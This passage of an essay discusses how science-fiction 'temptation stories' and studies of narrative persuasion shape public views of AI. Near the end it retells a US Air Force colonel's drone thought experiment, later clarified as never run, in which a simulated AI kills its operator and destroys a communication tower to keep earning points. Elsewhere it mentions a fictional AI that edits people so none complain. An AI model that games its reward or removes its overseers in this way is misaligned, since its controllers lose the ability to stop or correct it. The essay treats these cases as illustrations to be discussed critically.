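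The shortage of happy stories may limit what people can picture. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a good and a bad future with AI and robots, and separately asked what the student expected to happen. Most students found the bad future easier to imagine, and they often named a film to describe it. But they rarely took the films as predictions. The usual view was that science fiction greatly exaggerates a real problem, though two students thought it highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Many placed the worst outcomes one or two hundred years away.

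When the students did describe a good future, the most common theme by far was ease, with robots to cook, clean and wash the dishes. One student's bad future was a world where machines do everything and people sit at home all day "like in WALL-E". Both futures involve much the same machine, but they differ in how far it goes and what people do with their time. The students were a small group who weren't studying technical subjects, so they don't represent everyone, but the overlap suggests that the good and bad futures are closer than the labels "utopia" and "dystopia" imply.

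### What a story can still do

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that a story can reveal a possibility or a value without showing that anything is likely. *Fiction meets fact*, an article on a century of films about people and computers, takes roughly this position. It concludes that films give insight into a society's hopes and fears, and so into what may need regulating, but can't predict how technology will develop.

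I think the reply is right about value. A reader who finds that she would refuse the earring has learned something about herself, however rare magic earrings are. Yudkowsky's complaint about framing still partly applies, because a storyteller who chooses which options to present can steer a judgement about value as well as a guess about the future. The best protection is probably to read a second story slanted toward the opposite judgement.

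A story can show that an inference is unsafe. Suppose someone argues that if nobody using a machine ever complains, it can't be harming them. In "Friendship Is Optimal", nobody complains because the machine has edited the people who would. One coherent case is enough to refute the argument, even if the case is improbable. The story doesn't show that such a machine could be built, because an author can write a coherent story about something that physics forbids. It also doesn't provide the probability a government would need to decide how much money to spend on the danger.

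Also, someone who mentions a film didn't necessarily get the worry from it. An article in Policy Forum argues that citing *Frankenstein* or *Brave New World* helps people express concerns they have for other reasons, such as science's real failures. In the 1990s debates about research on human embryos, scientists and the politicians on their side brought up these books more often than their opponents did, to explain what the scientists were not doing.

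### Whether stories change minds

If vivid stories distort people's judgement as much as Yudkowsky fears, experiments should be able to detect the effect. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) looked for it in the debate about banning autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". As they explain in Good Authority, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used that label. They also asked everyone which science-fiction films they had seen, half of them before the questions about the weapons and half afterwards.

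Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter conclude that most people who fear these weapons fear the weapons themselves. But the reminder was mild. Participants only ticked the names of films on a list, so the experiment doesn't show that watching the films had no effect.

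Putting the reader into the story is a much stronger treatment. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about a possible future in which they are the main character. The system proposes an opening and short continuations, and the person accepts, rejects or rewrites them. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to medical training, and in the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on a related theme or used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

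| Topic and sample | Compared with | How close the issue felt | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, 1,007 people | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, 1,007 people | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10, not significant |
| Satellite security, 894 people | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, 894 people | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

When people wrote about their own lives, both issues felt closer to them by about the same amount, but their policy opinions shifted substantially only on satellites. The satellite effect of 0.54 means that a random person from the personal-story group would be more supportive than a random reader of the expert's story about 65% of the time. For science funding, the figure is about 55%. People who knew little about the topic generally shifted more, which fits the idea that a story has the most influence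 when the reader has little other information.

This is fairly good news for anyone trying to publicise a neglected risk, but it is also slightly alarming. The satellite story contained no new evidence that an attack was likely, yet people who co-wrote it wanted more money spent on preventing one. They may have understood for the first time how much depends on satellites, which would be a good reason to want this. Or they may have made the mistake that Yudkowsky described. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the issue felt to people, but not how accurately they judged the odds, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

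Stories that portray machines kindly can also change attitudes. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes*, short texts and videos about humanlike robots reduced negative attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations, a medium effect. Using a real machine seems to have a narrower effect than one might expect. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues gave some of their 220 participants a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never used one. As their title indicates, the conversation changed how people felt about what was in front of them but not about AI in general.

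None of these experiments tests a temptation story. The weapons in Young and Carpenter's survey fit the revolt plot, as does the golem in *Positive narrativity enhances sense of agency toward a VR avatar*. Participants heard either that the golem had protected some villagers from bandits or that it had turned on them. No group heard that the villagers had relied on the golem until they could no longer protect themselves.

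Two surveys come closer, but they only measure correlations. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports preliminary results in which people who had seen more robot films were more positive about robots, and *WALL-E* was one of the films that contributed. *WALL-E* contains a temptation story, but its hero is a lovable robot, and viewers may remember him better than the cruise ship. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, surveyed 1,015 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, which is what CelestAI offers. If the genre warns people against uploading, it isn't obvious that viewers are heeding the warnings. But people who like the idea of uploading may also be more likely to watch science fiction.

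A study could test the effect of a temptation story by having some people read "With Folded Hands ..." and others read a story about a robot revolt, then offering everyone a free trial of a helpful device and recording who asks how to cancel it. This would be a better test than asking about fear of robots, because nobody in Two Rivers is afraid of the humanoids on the first evening.

### Stories written on purpose

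The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about threats including AI, has run contests for stories set in a plausible and pleasant 2045. Its futures director, Emilia Javorsky, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the institute's early days every article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The contests counter a skew toward frightening stories by encouraging happy ones, which may be useful for the imagination but doesn't make the happy stories any better as evidence.

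In March 2023 a fiction writer using the name Bard posted "AI Fables" on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI. He wanted short fireside stories that each conveyed an idea about AI. He started from another writer's list of messages worth spreading, but he was "allergic to propaganda" and preferred smaller ideas that would help readers think the matter through without telling them what to conclude. Tales of djinn and golems, for example, already illustrate Wiener's point about literal wishes. Bard hoped somebody would write an equally good fable about a machine that ends up with aims its makers never gave it.

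Bard's distinction is sensible, since a reader can test an idea such as "this instruction has a loophole" for herself, but she has to trust the author about a message such as "this research is vital". It doesn't fully remove the problem, because the author of a fable still chooses which idea to present and an ending that makes it look important. One commenter recommended a contest for stories about advanced AI with happy outcomes and added that it was undoubtedly propaganda of some sort.

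Yudkowsky replied that writers should avoid stories about neutral genies, which grant the wish as worded. He had written about them himself when it seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. Developers now train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, and he thinks nobody can give a system preferences that will still hold once it becomes much smarter. On this view, a story about a badly worded wish misleads people by suggesting that a well-worded one would work.

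Another commenter disagreed, arguing that such tales show why it matters to get the wish right, and that present methods may never produce a superintelligent machine, or may yet let people set its aims. The two seem to be judging different uses of the same stories. Yudkowsky is judging the genie as a forecast of how AI will go wrong, and he could be right about that. His opponent is using it to illustrate how hard it is to say what one wants, a difficulty that exists whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine.

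If Yudkowsky is right, some temptation stories are weaker guides to real machines than others. The humanoids' slogan and CelestAI's "friendship and ponies" are exact instructions that the machines follow forever, and Iceman, who created CelestAI, has said that AI didn't develop that way. "Helen O'Loy" and "The Veldt" need only a machine that people find pleasant to have around. Companies can produce such a machine by rewarding whatever users like, without writing any rules.

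The same discussion also shows how a fable can be mistaken for fact. A commenter posted what he called a great one from the US Air Force. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, its chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points in a simulation for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to hold fire, it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. Hamilton told this in the past tense, as something "we" had trained, but later explained that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. That is a fair defence of an illustration, provided there are independent reasons to expect such behaviour, but people who had heard the story as a report thought it was evidence.

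### Running the experiment

We could have learned more from Hamilton's story if someone had tested what it describes. Rahwan and colleagues want behavioural scientists to run such tests on technologies that don't exist yet, an approach they call "science fiction science". Researchers simulate an imagined technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure their behaviour. They aim to get round Collingridge's dilemma by learning about a technology's harms while it is still easy to change.

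The simulation can be a written description, a mock-up of an app, virtual reality or a staged situation. In "Wizard of Oz" studies, a hidden person plays the part of the machine. One such study tested whether people would obey a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck by itself while the experimenters controlled its decisions. The best-known example of the method is the Moral Machine, for which Rahwan and colleagues collected over 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

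The results may not carry over to the future. People may not behave in a simulation as they would after years with the real thing, and they may fill gaps in the description with what they have seen in films. The technology may also turn out differently. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve the mind, but the field developed in a different direction. Society may change too, as when the Covid pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes and have moderate effects that show up quickly.

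This advice excludes most of what happens in temptation stories. No laboratory can keep people on a cruise ship for seven centuries or let a whole civilisation forget how its power stations work. But the stories also rely on smaller premises that an experiment could test in a few weeks. One is that the longer people follow good advice, the less able or willing they are to do without it.

To test this, researchers could have 300 people run a simulated market stall for twenty short sessions over a month. Because the researchers write the market's rules, they can supply an adviser that is always right, which no study of an existing chatbot can do. One group gets the adviser in every session, another in alternate sessions, and a third only in the last two. Before the end, the researchers ask each person for the smallest payment she would accept to give up the adviser. They then draw an offer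 at random and pay it if it is at least as high as her figure, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Finally, everyone runs the stall alone.

Suppose people earn £7 a session with the adviser. Someone new to it earns £5 alone, so the adviser is worth £2 a session to her. Someone who has used it all month earns only £4 alone, so it is worth £3 to her. If the month-long user asks for £3 to work a session without it, her lost skill explains the whole difference between the two. If she asks for £5, the extra £2 must have another explanation, perhaps that she has come to dislike deciding. If both groups earn the same alone and ask for the same payment, the premise has failed, at least for market stalls. The group that has the adviser in every other session would show whether regular practice helps.

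Pretending to sell vegetables for a month differs from living with the earring for life, and people may care too little about the stall to form any habit. The experiment could still distinguish people who can't manage without the adviser from those who could but would rather not. But a participant's asking price can't show whether she is worse off for having come to dislike making decisions.
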